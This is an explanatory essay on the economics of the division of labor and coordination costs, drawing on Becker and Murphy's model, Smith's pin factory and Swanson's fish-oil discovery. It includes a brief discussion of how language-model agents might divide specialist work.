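# Division of labor, coordination costs and the integration of specialist knowledge

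## Why divided knowledge has to be put back together

Division of labor means splitting a piece of work among people who each do only part of it. Economists have studied it since the eighteenth century, chiefly to find out why it makes workers so much more productive and what keeps it from going further. Researchers who study organizations took it up later, asking how a hospital, a firm or a laboratory can use knowledge that its members hold separately. Either way, somebody has to fit the parts together again, and the effort this takes reduces the gain from splitting the work.

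Specialization means concentrating a worker's time and learning on a narrow set of tasks. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, use surgery as an example. A doctor who specializes in surgery is more productive than one who operates only occasionally, partly because practice improves the skill and partly because the specialist has more reason to invest in learning it. Becker and Murphy assume that workers start out alike, so in their account the surgeon's advantage comes from specializing.

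Suppose two mechanics each work 2,000 hours a year, on cars that need equal amounts of brake work and transmission work. Keeping up with each kind of work takes a mechanic 200 hours of study a year. If both mechanics do everything, each studies for 400 hours and repairs for 1,600, so the shop gets 3,200 hours of repair. If one does the brakes and the other the transmissions, each studies for 200 hours and the shop gets 3,600. The extra 400 hours come from not learning the same things twice, and any speed the mechanics gain through practice would add to that.

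But now every car has to pass from one mechanic to the other. Sometimes the second misreads the first one's note and takes apart the wrong thing. If they split the revenue evenly, each may work a little less, since the other gets half of what any extra effort earns. And a mechanic who knows that no car can leave without his work can hold out for a larger share. Coordination cost is the total of these losses from having to combine the specialists' work. Once it passes 400 hours a year, the two would do better to go back to repairing whole cars. Becker and Murphy argue that such losses grow with the number of specialists, and that they are smaller where workers trust one another and courts enforce contracts.

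A shop may also have too little work to specialize. If the town brings in only 900 hours of transmission work a year, the transmission specialist is idle for half the year, however smoothly the two mechanics cooperate. Economists call this limit the extent of the market. The number of buyers and workers who can trade with one another limits how narrow a specialty can be and still be profitable. Adam Smith thought this was the main limit on specialization.

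Whatever limits specialization, it has increased greatly. Becker and Murphy write that probably no more than 15 percent of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, while over 75 percent of physicians in the United States specialized by the time of their paper. European cities of the sixteenth century had perhaps a few hundred occupations, while the telephone directory of a small American city listed thousands of specialized services. As a result, a typical worker in a rich economy has a much smaller share of the knowledge that economy uses than a worker in a poor one.

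Knowledge integration means applying separately held pieces of knowledge to one problem. It doesn't require everyone to learn everything. A surgeon relies on what the anesthetist knows without studying it. In other cases one person learns both fields, as a growing number of people with advanced degrees in both law and economics have done. Becker and Murphy note that joint degrees are less common in health economics, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment than a law degree.

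People can also use each other's knowledge without meeting. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Becker and Murphy quote, wrote in 1945 that the economic problem is how to use knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality", and he credited the price system with solving much of it. A manufacturer who sees the price of copper rise uses less copper without needing to know why the price rose. Research has little comparable to the price system. No price goes up when a finding in one journal would be useful to the readers of another, so the finding can stay in print for years without reaching them.

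### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known demonstration of such a gap came from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago who was a mathematician by background and had no medical degree. In 1986 he published an argument about Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold triggers spasms in the small blood vessels of the fingers, temporarily cutting off blood flow.

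Don Swanson combined two bodies of medical research. In one, researchers had shown that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and makes platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, less likely to clump. In the other, researchers had described how such changes might relieve Raynaud's syndrome. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which by his own account nobody had proposed in print.

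The following year Swanson (1987) described how well hidden the connection had been. His argument rested on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's, and the two groups almost never cited each other. The usual library tools did not help either, because other papers did not cite the two groups together, the groups did not draw on the same earlier work, and the subject terms that indexers gave them showed no statistical association. Swanson found the link by trial and error, and left open whether anyone could turn such searching into a method.

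He called this "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of his ideas, the term refers to published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another. He later found other cases, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

Soon afterwards, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College ran a clinical test of the fish-oil idea with 32 Raynaud's patients. Each patient took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither patients nor researchers knew which. The researchers measured blood flow in the fingers in water baths as cold as 10 °C and timed how long the flow took to stop. Their full account, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), shows that the median time in the fish-oil group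 rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

In the trial, fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, but not those with the secondary form, which accompanies illnesses such as scleroderma. Among the primary patients, cold exposure triggered an attack at the start of the trial but not at a later visit in five of the eleven taking fish oil, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil.

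In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to the journal that had published his 1987 article, Swanson (1989) took the first report of the Albany trial as support for his argument. The support was modest, since the comparison of attacks rests on twenty people. The evidence was not much better twenty years later. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 randomized trials of unconventional treatments, three of them on essential fatty acids, the group that includes the active parts of fish oil. It found no significant difference for the nutritional supplements and judged most of the 20 trials to be of poor quality. Fish oil therefore remained unproven as a treatment, though three small trials could hardly rule it out.

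Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007) doubt that there was much of a gap to close. In *Literature-Related Discovery*, they call the fish-oil link "an incremental discovery at best". They point to a 1984 paper by Woodcock and colleagues whose title already reported a beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease (disease of the blood vessels outside the heart and brain). Many hospitals list Raynaud's under that heading. Kostoff and colleagues attribute the apparent gap to poor indexing and searches that left out synonyms, and think that doctors in the field had the information all along.

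They concede that none of the earlier papers mentioned Raynaud's, and that the verdict depends on how broadly one defines the Raynaud's literature. On their reading, Swanson connected work on related conditions that went by different names, which is a smaller feat than connecting two sciences. Still, a physician who searched for the disease by name would have missed the fish-oil work.

Their own study of Raynaud's is perhaps better evidence that unconnected findings are common. They searched the medical database for the same years as Swanson, without the numerical filters he had used to narrow his candidates, and found about 130 possible treatments, from guar gum to nitric oxide. Each was a hypothesis that would need laboratory and clinical work before anyone could call it a discovery. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the point more generally, noting that a large network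 of published knowledge contains an enormous number of paths between concepts, most of them scientifically meaningless. Finding connections is therefore only part of the work of integrating knowledge. Someone also has to pick out the few worth testing and test them.

### Many specialties in one system

The same paper describes this kind of search as particularly suitable for machines because it requires more reading than any person can do. Computer programs for it have existed since the 1990s. Language models, which developers train on very large collections of text to predict what comes next, raise the broader possibility of a single system with some knowledge of nearly every specialty.

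A model's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training fixes, of which a large model has many billions. Its context is the text it has in front of it while answering: the question, any documents the user has supplied, and whatever the model has written so far. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) cites a definition from OpenAI that counts both what the model reads and what it writes, measured in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. The weights are like a doctor's medical education, and the context is like a patient's chart, which is precise and which the doctor can use throughout the appointment without memorizing it.

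In Swanson's case, a model trained on the fish-oil and Raynaud's articles would carry something of both in its weights, or a user could put all 59 articles into its context. Either way, one system would have both literatures, but it would still have to infer the connection between them, as Swanson did when he had both sets of articles.

An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and keeps its own running context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans toward a goal and acts with little or no human oversight. It also lists delegating tasks to other agents among the things an agent may do, so agents can divide labor.

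Agents that run on the same weights, each with its own context, are copies with identical lasting knowledge, which no two human specialists have. They differ in what they have encountered since they started. If one copy reads papers on fish oil while another reads about Raynaud's, each has material the other lacks until one writes something down and the other reads it.

### What is in dispute

Economists disagree about what limits specialization. If the main limit is the extent of the market, larger towns and wider trade should keep producing narrower specialists. If the main limit is coordination cost, specialists in a very large market should be much less specialized than its size would allow, and better communication should increase specialization more than additional customers would. Becker and Murphy think coordination cost is more often the limit in modern economies. The two limits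 are hard to tell apart by comparing cities, because bigger cities tend to have both more customers and easier communication.

Coordination costs are harder still to estimate in research. Failures of coordination in a garage come to light within days, because it cannot hand over a car with no brakes. But two fields of medicine can each publish good work for decades without anyone combining their results, and there is no customer to complain. Part of the cost in research may therefore be discoveries that nobody makes, which do not appear in any budget. The time team members spend explaining things to one another is easier to measure, but researchers still have to weigh it against what the team gains from having more kinds of knowledge.

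People disagree about how much of the effort of combining specialist knowledge AI removes. One view is that a system that has learned every field has already combined their knowledge, or can do so with almost no effort. But a model may store two facts and fail to connect them, which researchers test with questions whose answer depends on a linking fact that the question leaves out. A team made up of copies of one model raises a similar problem. The copies share a vocabulary and training, and may have less reason than people to shirk or bargain over shares, but they still have separate contexts. Only measurement can settle whether passing findings between those contexts takes almost no effort or uses up much of the gain from dividing the work.

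## The view that market size limits specialization

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the size of the market determines how far the division of labor can go. He opened the book with the division of labor, but Yang and Ng (1998), in *Specialization and Division of Labor*, find the idea in Plato and Xenophon, and note that several writers had listed its main advantages before Smith.

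### The pin factory

Smith's first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor* in Econlib's edition, describes how workshops made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, a fourth sharpened the point, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith had seen a small, poorly equipped workshop where ten men did all of them. When they worked hard, they made about twelve pounds of pins a day, at more than 4,000 pins to the pound. That is over 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought a man working alone and without training in the trade could not make twenty pins a day, and perhaps not even one. By that estimate, each of the ten men made at least 240 times as many pins as an untrained man working alone.

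Splitting up the tasks accounts for only part of that gain, because the lone man in the comparison has never learned pin-making and does not know the machinery. Smith attributed the training and most of the machinery to the division of labor too, since neither would have been worthwhile until pin-making became a separate trade.

Adam Smith gave three reasons why dividing work makes people more productive, one of which is practice. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones a day, and one who made them as a sideline could make up to a thousand. Smith had seen boys who had never done any other work make more than 2,300, a little over twice as many as the part-time nailer. All of them used a hammer and a fire, so this comparison isolates the effect of practice better than the pin example does.

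Another reason is the time people lose switching between tasks. A weaver who also farms has to walk between loom and field, and Smith believed that people dawdle whenever they change tasks. His last reason was the invention of machinery, since someone who does a single operation all day is likely to find an easier way to do it. He described a boy who opened and closed a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to a moving part, so that the engine worked the valve itself and he could go and play.

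Smith applied the same reasoning to science. He credited some inventions to "philosophers", people whose trade was to observe, because they could often combine "the powers of the most distant and dissimilar objects". He added that philosophy was splitting into branches, and that this increased the total amount of knowledge. He did not ask in that chapter whether a philosopher who kept to one branch could still combine distant things. Swanson's fish-oil case suggests that specialization makes such combinations harder.

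### Porters, nailers and ships

A man who makes only pins has far more of them than he can use, so he depends on other people having something to give him in exchange. If too few people can trade with him, he has to make other things as well. Smith's third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, illustrates this with the porter, who can find steady work only in a large town. In the remote Highlands of Scotland, every farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family. A country carpenter also made furniture, wheels, plows and wagons. A nailer who made a thousand nails a day, three hundred days a year, would make 300,000 nails, but Smith thought the inland Highlands could not buy even one day's output in a year.

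Cheaper transport brings more buyers within reach. Smith calculated that a wagon with two men and eight horses took about six weeks to carry four tons from London to Edinburgh and bring as much back. In the same time, a ship with six or eight men could carry two hundred tons each way, which would take fifty wagons, a hundred men and four hundred horses by land. William Playfair, who edited *The Wealth of Nations* in 1805, put a wagon's load at eight tons, but by that figure one ship would still replace twenty-five wagons.

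Smith concluded that trades would subdivide first along coasts and navigable rivers, and cited Egypt, Bengal, eastern China and the American colonies as examples. Borders could also shrink a market. He wrote that the Danube was of little use to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary because none of them controlled it all the way to the sea.

Smith's examples illustrate the view well but do not test it. He also described a limit on specialization that does not depend on the number of buyers. Plowing, sowing and reaping come at different seasons, so nobody can do just one of them all year, however much grain people want. Yang and Ng read this as an early argument about coordination cost.

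### How many clients a specialist needs

The same reasoning applies to anyone who has to pay for training before practicing a specialty. Suppose a woman earns $48,000 a year in a music shop, doing a little of everything. To become a full-time piano tuner, she would need a course and tools, and the loan for them would cost her $12,000 a year. Tuning would have to bring in $60,000 a year to match her pay at the shop. If each client is worth $120 a year after expenses, she needs 500 clients, and if one household in twenty keeps a piano in tune, she needs a market of 10,000 households. In a town of 4,000 households, she would have 200 clients and earn $24,000 before loan payments, so she stays in the shop and tunes pianos on the side.

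In general, the smallest market that supports one specialist has *F*/(*m* × *s*) households, where *F* is the yearly cost the specialist must cover (including the earnings given up), *m* is the yearly profit per client and *s* is the share of households that become clients. For a tuner who works only on concert grands, longer training raises *F* to $75,000. Each client brings in a profit of $300 a year, but only one household in a thousand owns such a piano. She therefore needs 250 clients, which requires a market of 250,000 households.

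Travel costs limit specialization in the same way. The tuner in the small town could try to earn the missing $36,000 in neighboring towns. If each outside client costs her $80 a year in travel, she keeps $40 from each and needs 900 of them. If a new road cuts the travel cost to $20, she keeps $100 from each and needs only 360.

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, estimated such minimums for trades in 202 isolated American towns, using the same ratio of fixed cost to profit per customer. They were studying how competition changes as more firms enter a market, but their estimates also show how much the minimum varies by trade. A town needed about 500 people to support its first druggist or tire dealer, and between 700 and 900 for its first doctor or dentist. Of the 202 towns, 28 had no druggist and 173 had no optician.

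### Young on how specialization enlarges the market

A single specialist, such as a piano tuner, takes the size of the market as given, but the American economist Allyn Young argued that the market of a whole economy grows as it specializes. Young (1928), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress*, measured a market by buying power rather than by area or population. People can buy only as much as they produce. Specialization lets them produce more, so they can buy more from one another, and the larger market supports further specialization. Smith's claim that the division of labor depends on the size of the market then means that the division of labor "depends in large part upon the division of labour". If bakers can make twice as much bread, they have more to offer for shoes and furniture, and shoemakers may find it worthwhile to split up their own work. This continues only while people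 want a good deal more of each product as it gets cheaper.

Young thought that the largest gains came from what he called roundabout production, or making tools first and then using them. It would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to use Henry Ford's specialized equipment to build only a hundred cars. He also thought that Smith had missed the main link between divided work and machinery, which is that splitting a complicated process produces simple steps, some of which a machine can do.

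Young also described how whole industries split. The successors of the early printers include printers and makers of wood pulp, paper, ink and type, and some of their suppliers also sell to other industries. Each of these specialized firms can afford equipment that no single printer could use fully.

Young used the argument to explain why American industry produced more per worker than British industry. Other writers credited better managers, but he saw no evidence of better management other than the higher output itself. Leaving natural resources aside, he thought the most important factor was the size of a home market with no internal tariffs. He did not measure this effect, and he listed several things that slow the process, including scarce materials and the time needed to learn new trades and build up capital.

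Sandilands (2000) concludes from Young's work that growth is itself a major source of growth. Zhou (2004), in *The division of labor and the extent of the market*, formally models the same two-way link. In his model, firms make fewer kinds of goods as the market grows, and real wages, his measure of the market, rise as firms specialize. The model makes Young's reasoning precise but does not show how strong the effect is in practice.

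### Stigler's puzzle

If a larger output always allows a finer division of labor and lower costs, the biggest pin factory can undercut the others until it is the only one left. Yet many industries have plenty of competing firms. Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, posed the dilemma that either most industries should be monopolies or Smith's claim was false or unimportant.

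He resolved the problem by treating a firm as a bundle of functions, such as buying materials, making the product, storing it, selling it and giving customers credit. In some functions the cost per unit falls as volume grows, and in others it rises. A firm stops growing when the rising costs outweigh the falling ones. It would then like to hand over the functions that get cheaper with volume to an outside specialist who performs them for many firms.

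Suppose every weaving firm dyes its own cloth. A dye crew costs $1,000 a week however much it dyes, and the dye costs $1 a bolt, so a firm that weaves 100 bolts a week pays $11 a bolt. A separate dyer who serves ten such firms spends $2 a bolt. At first this dyer has a monopoly, but it cannot charge more than $11, or the weavers would go back to dyeing their own cloth. As the industry grows, there is enough work for other dyers to set up, and competition brings the price down.

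With only two weaving firms, there may be too little cloth to support a dyer, so Stigler expected each firm to keep dyeing its own. Becker and Murphy object that one of the weavers could dye for both without depending on dyeing for its income. But a weaver that also dyes a competitor's cloth has more to manage, and Stigler himself wrote that the more functions a firm takes on, the greater its task of coordinating them. His defense of Smith therefore relies partly on coordination cost.

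De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2006), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, think there was no dilemma because Stigler confused the gains from specialization with economies of scale, the savings that one firm makes by producing more. Specialization brings gains when an industry as a whole divides its work into more steps, whether one firm or many carry them out. Young had already warned against assuming that such gains must lead to monopoly.

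Stigler's own best example, the Birmingham gun trade, supports them. In 1861 about 5,800 people made guns there, most of them in one small district. The master gun-maker usually owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks, sights and triggers from independent makers and passed them to a long series of craftsmen, who each did one step of the assembly. The division of labor was extreme without any large firm. But Stigler added in a footnote that American methods later transformed the gun trade, and he suspected that Birmingham's organization had been poor at technical experiments.

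He expected the range of work firms do to change over the life of an industry. In a new industry, firms have to do nearly everything themselves because no one yet sells the parts or machines they need. As the industry grows, they hand over one function after another to specialist firms, and when it declines they take some of them back. Cotton mills, for example, at first built their own machinery, but machine-building later became a separate industry.

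For broader evidence he compared two surveys of American companies with more than one factory. The share in which one factory supplied another with materials fell from 13 percent in 1919 to 10 percent in 1937. He called these figures inconclusive because such companies had probably grown in relative importance and might account for a larger share of output than before.

### Bigger places and cheaper transport

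Smith's view predicts that specialties multiply with population and trade. *Revisiting Adam Smith and the Division of Labor* (Carollo, Cohen and Huang, 2025) tests this by counting the job titles that Americans gave to census takers. The number of distinct titles rose from about 800 in 1860 to more than 6,000 in 1940, with comparatively little growth in farming, as Smith would have expected. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between observations) in a county's population was associated with 80 percent more titles, and the same increase in its access to buyers elsewhere in the country was associated with 14 percent more.

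Both results fit Smith's claim. The effect of trade access looks small if buyers reached by rail count as much as neighbors, but many workers, such as barbers, can serve only people nearby. The population result is stronger, but it also fits the coordination-cost explanation.

Cheaper trade does not widen the market for every firm. Sascha Becker, Hartmut Egger and colleagues (2025) find in *Division of Labor in the Global Economy* that trade makes workers more efficient in plants that export and less efficient in plants that do not. One plausible reason is that plants that sell only at home can lose customers to foreign competitors.

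Becker and Murphy ask why England's pin factories did not merge and divide the work further, since pins were cheap to ship even in Smith's day.

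## The view that coordination costs limit specialization

Becker and Murphy suspect that the pin factories stayed separate because combining them would have cost more than it brought in. Their 1992 article develops this idea in a short model in which either coordination costs or the size of the market can limit specialization.

### How the model works

Becker and Murphy imagine a product that requires a very large number of tasks, all of them necessary, so the slowest task limits how much a team can produce. All workers start with equal ability and time. A team is any group that splits the tasks, whether within one firm or across several firms that trade with one another. In a team of *n* workers, each takes 1/*n* of the tasks.

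Each worker spends part of the time learning a task and the rest doing it. Skill is proportional to learning time raised to a power θ (theta). If θ is 0.5, four times as much learning makes a worker twice as skilled, and output is highest when the worker spends a third of the time learning. General knowledge, which is useful across many tasks, makes each hour of learning more productive.

In a team of four, each member does a quarter of the tasks and can spend four times as long on each as a lone worker could. With four times the hours and twice the skill, the team produces eight times as much on every task, or twice as much per head. In general, a team of *n* produces n^θ times as much per head as someone working alone.

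Coordination cost pulls the other way. Becker and Murphy assume that it also rises with the size of the team, by λ·n^β per head, where λ (lambda) sets how expensive coordination is and β (beta) how quickly the cost grows. Net output per head is then

y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

Here H is general knowledge, γ measures how strongly H raises output, and A is the state of technology. A lone worker would produce A·H^γ if there were no coordination cost.

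A team should keep growing as long as one more member adds more to output per head than to cost per head. The gain from a slightly larger team is θ·A·H^γ·n^(θ−1), and the extra cost is β·λ·n^(β−1). Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the best team size:

n* = (θ·A·H^γ / (β·λ))^(1/(β−θ))

The solution requires β to be greater than θ, so that costs eventually rise faster than gains. If β and θ were equal and A·H^γ were greater than λ, every extra member would increase the net gain, and only the size of the market would limit how large teams grow, as Smith thought.

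### A worked example

Suppose a lone worker would produce 100 before any coordination cost, θ is 0.5, β is 1 and λ is 10. Before coordination costs, each person's output then grows with the square root of the team's size, and each member adds 10 to every person's coordination cost. The formula gives a best team size of (0.5 × 100 / 10)², or 25.

| Team size | Output per head before coordination cost | Coordination cost per head | Net output per head |
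|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 9 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 16 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| 25 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 36 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

(Even the lone worker bears a cost of 10, despite having nobody to coordinate with. This is an oddity of the simple formula and does not change the best size.)

Output per head changes little near the best team size. Teams of 16 and 36 both produce only 4 percent less per head than a team of 25. Competition would therefore put little pressure on a team that was somewhat too small or too large, and an industry could contain teams of quite different sizes.

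If the cost of coordinating with each teammate halves, so that λ falls to 5, the best team size grows from 25 to 100. Net output per head doubles to 500, whereas it would have risen only to 375 had the team stayed at 25. Coordination cost per head also doubles, from 250 to 500, because each worker now has to coordinate with four times as many people. With these exponents, coordination takes half of gross output at the best team size, whatever the value of λ. High coordination costs therefore don't necessarily mean that an economy is bad at coordinating.

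Market size limits specialization when the market has fewer people than the best team would need. In a market of nine workers, everyone joins the same team and each produces 210. Each is also the only person with a particular skill and so has some monopoly power. Becker and Murphy think this may well describe many specialists in small towns. Halving λ there would raise output per head to 255, but specialization would not increase, because everyone is already on the team.

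In a market of 1,000 workers, the model gives forty teams of 25, with forty people in every specialty. Adding workers would create more teams but would not make anyone more specialized. Only lower coordination costs, better technology or more knowledge would increase specialization.

### Why more knowledge makes specialists narrower

In this model, people with more general knowledge do a narrower range of work. If technology or general knowledge improves enough to double A·H^γ from 100 to 200, the best team size grows from 25 to 100, and each worker's share of the tasks shrinks from 4 percent to 1 percent. A better-educated worker gains more from each hour spent learning a specialty, so the benefit of concentrating those hours on fewer tasks rises, while the cost of coordinating a team of a given size does not change.

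Becker and Murphy use this to explain why specialization has grown along with science. British civil engineers founded their society in 1818, mechanical engineers in 1847, electrical engineers in 1871 and automobile engineers in 1906. The first three American economics journals, founded between 1886 and 1911, covered the whole subject. Many more have been founded since, and most cover a small part of it, such as applied econometrics or economic demography. Becker and Murphy agree with Smith that dividing labor increases knowledge, and add that more knowledge also leads to more division of labor.

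The growth of engineering and economics fits their account, but their result depends on coordination cost staying the same as workers become more productive. If coordination takes up working time, its cost rises with their productivity. Suppose coordinating with each team member takes up 1 percent of everyone's time, and output per head otherwise grows with the square root of team size. Output per head is then highest with 33 members, whether a lone worker produces 100 or 200 units.

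*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a recent model of firms of programmers, has the same property. Greater competence raises output at every firm size without changing the best size, while better coordination makes the best size larger. Whether general knowledge narrows specialties therefore depends on the form of the coordination cost, and Becker and Murphy chose a form in which general knowledge does narrow them.

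### Specialization and growth

Becker and Murphy also use the model to explain how an economy can keep growing by accumulating knowledge. They assume that γ is below 1 and that each addition to a worker's knowledge is worth less than the one before, because people can only absorb so much. This alone would stop growth, but more knowledge also makes larger teams worthwhile, in which each worker has fewer tasks and can use new knowledge better.

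In the worked example, let γ be 0.5. Doubling general knowledge then raises a lone worker's output before coordination cost by only 41 percent. But it also raises the best team size from 25 to 50, and with the larger team, net output per head doubles. If people turn whatever they do not consume into further knowledge, the economy can grow at a steady rate. Growth would gradually fade if γ were 0.4 and speed up if it were 0.6. In general, growth fades if β·γ is less than β − θ, holds steady if the two are equal, and accelerates if β·γ is greater.

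By the same reasoning, a country with stable laws and cheaper coordination should be richer and tend to grow faster, because its people gain more from learning. If an economist divided growth between capital, labor and schooling, this gain would be part of the unexplained remainder.

For growth to continue in this way, the market must be big enough for the next, larger team. With γ at 0.5, the best team size doubles each time knowledge doubles. Once the team includes everyone in the market, extra knowledge brings diminishing returns again, so Smith's limit could come back in the long run. Becker and Murphy contrast their model with one that Yang and Borland published in 1991, in which growth must eventually slow because the gains from dividing labor run out.

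Becker and Murphy apply the same reasoning to teaching. They predict that people who train future teachers will have more knowledge than those who train ordinary workers, because what they teach will pass through more generations of students. Since more knowledge goes with narrower specialties, these teachers should also be more specialized. Becker and Murphy do not test this prediction.

### Pediatricians, historians and honeybees

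Their evidence is mostly everyday examples. Most pediatricians in a city treat all kinds of childhood illness. A doctor who saw only ear infections would become better at treating them, but parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors to find out. Some pediatricians specialize in liver disease or cancer, because these take so much knowledge to detect and treat that the gain from specializing justifies the extra visits and letters between doctors.

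A historian who studied only a few years could become more expert on them, but would constantly need colleagues' work on the surrounding years, since the events of 1848, for example, have causes in 1847. Historians reduce this coordination cost by choosing longer periods that stand more or less on their own. Other scholars, such as economists who also take law degrees, avoid the need to coordinate by learning both subjects. Of Becker and Murphy's examples, these two come closest to research, and in both, scholars respond to coordination costs by learning more broadly.

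Becker and Murphy's remaining examples come from families, industry and honeybees. In traditional societies, husbands, wives and children divided work extensively, and Becker and Murphy suggest that affection made this easier because relatives were less inclined to shirk or to fight over shares. Computer firms gathered in Silicon Valley, and clothing firms on the West Side of Manhattan, because specialized companies can deal with one another more cheaply when they are close together. Honeybees divide their work according to how hard it is to communicate where the food is. They also divide it less by age in small colonies, which Becker and Murphy count as a case where market size limits specialization.

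Becker and Murphy's account also implies that workers in centrally planned economies should be less specialized, because those economies make poor use of prices to coordinate. They found no systematic evidence on this, although firms in planned economies were certainly large and made far more of their own inputs than firms elsewhere.

These cases all fit the model but test it only weakly. In the model, every task depends equally on the others, but the pediatricians and historians illustrate that some places to divide the work are better than others. A historian can stop at the end of a war more easily than in the middle of one, and the number of specialists alone does not capture that difference.

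### Many specialists with the same skills

Becker and Murphy's most direct argument against Smith is that many specialists in the same market do much the same work. If only the number of customers limited specialization, two specialists offering the same service would divide it between them and each become more expert. But pediatricians in one medical group have closely related skills and draw on the same patients, and any publisher in a big city can choose among many copy editors and translators with similar skills. Becker and Murphy conclude that market size cannot be the main limit in such cases.

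They concede that these facts have other possible explanations. The translators may differ in quality, so that each serves a separate part of the market after all. Two doctors who look like competitors may serve different neighborhoods. Location is a weak explanation for pediatricians in the same practice, but differences in quality are hard to rule out anywhere, because almost no two professionals are alike.

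The same difficulty affects comparisons of cities and explanations of the growth of specialization over the past few centuries. That growth may reflect cheaper transport, as Smith's followers argue, or more knowledge and lower coordination costs. Becker and Murphy think that knowledge and coordination were "by far" the more fundamental forces, and that merchants looked for larger markets partly because larger teams had become worthwhile. They offer no measurements to support this.

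### Why the pin factories did not merge

For pins, historical records are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations. Becker and Murphy mention that each factory may have made pins of a different quality or served a separate local market, though Smith wrote nothing about quality.

Separate local markets do little to explain why Gloucester, a center of the English trade, had so many pin firms. Victoria County History's *Gloucester, 1720-1835* (1988) counts eleven there in 1802, which employed 1,500 people in the city and surrounding area. Cox (2005), in *Gloucester Folk Museum and the Mechanisation of the Pin Industry*, puts the number of factories at nine. Either way, many firms close together competed for the same customers. Gloucester's pin makers all had warehouses in London, where they sold most of their output, and three of them agreed on prices there from 1827. These records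 describe the trade a generation or more after Smith wrote, but nothing suggests that pins were harder to ship in his day.

Quality did vary between cities. Cox notes that Bristol's makers had a reputation for cheap, low-quality pins, and that their competition helped to break the price agreement in the 1830s. The difference in quality might explain why Bristol and Gloucester had separate firms, but it is a less convincing explanation for why Gloucester alone had nine or eleven.

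Another explanation, based on French records, is that pin makers may have run out of useful ways to divide the work. In *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making*, Peaucelle and Guthrie (2011) examine eighteenth-century descriptions of the trade in Normandy. They find that Smith's eighteen operations are a count of steps, several of them repeated, and that the workers had only eight or nine trades. From the work rates in one description, they calculate that a workshop needed 21 people to keep its specialists busy, 11 of them women fixing heads onto pins.

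Those eleven women had identical skills and worked for the same employer, so a shortage of customers cannot explain why they did not specialize further. Some workshops had tried to divide the work further by having a child slip the head onto the wire, so that a woman only had to strike it into place. This failed because a woman could do both jobs at once, threading with her left hand while she worked the press with her right hand and foot.

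In 1794 the village of Bourth had 500 pin makers in 70 workshops, some with fewer than six workers and the largest with twenty. Peaucelle and Guthrie conclude that larger workshops were no more productive. They infer this mainly because workshops of different sizes used the same tools and survived side by side. We would also expect this if output changes little around the best size, as in the worked example.

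Workshops could also share a specialist without merging. The man who cut the wire into pins was so fast that even a large workshop could not occupy him for a whole day. In this case the amount of work did limit specialization, as Smith would have said, and the cutter solved the problem by working for several workshops. Becker and Murphy's definition of a team allows for this, since team members can work for different firms.

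It also makes their question about mergers harder to interpret. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked what stops a firm from taking over one more transaction, given that buying on the market has its own costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. Separate factories may therefore be dividing their work through trade, so the number of firms is weak evidence of how specialized the workers are.

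A merger can fail because of coordination costs, the reason Becker and Murphy give. In *Organizing Intelligence*, two firms of six programmers have a combined output of 59.5, while a merged firm of twelve would produce only 57.2. But coordination may not have been the only obstacle in the pin trade. Becker and Murphy assume that workers can divide any job into ever smaller tasks and gain something each time. If the gains stop after eight or nine trades, as they may have in pin making, merging the factories would not help even without coordination costs.

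### A cost without an explanation

It is unclear whether the failed experiment with the children is evidence for or against Becker and Murphy. One could count the time lost in passing each pin from child to woman as a coordination cost, or equally conclude that threading and striking are a single task. The model does not settle this, because it includes coordination cost only as a quantity that rises with the size of the team.

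This is a more serious weakness than the ones they concede. They list plausible causes, including shirking, bargaining over shares and misleading information, but the formula combines these into λ and β. In the worked example, a team of 25 implies that λ is 10, and a team of 100 would imply that it is 5. An economist who finds less specialization than expected can always conclude that coordination costs must be high. Testing the claim requires measuring these costs separately or finding a case in which coordination became easier while knowledge and the number of customers stayed the same. Such cases are rare, because a better road or a telephone line also brings in more customers.

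Economists still use the trade-off, and *The Division of Understanding* (2026) credits Becker and Murphy with identifying it. In *Contracts and the Division of Labor*, Acemoglu, Antràs and Helpman (2005) object that Becker and Murphy do not show how and why coordination costs differ between industries and societies, and trace part of the difference to contracts that leave some of the work unspecified. The explanation in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) starts instead from the time workers lose at each hand-off, which depends on where the firm divides the work.

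## Economic models of where coordination costs come from

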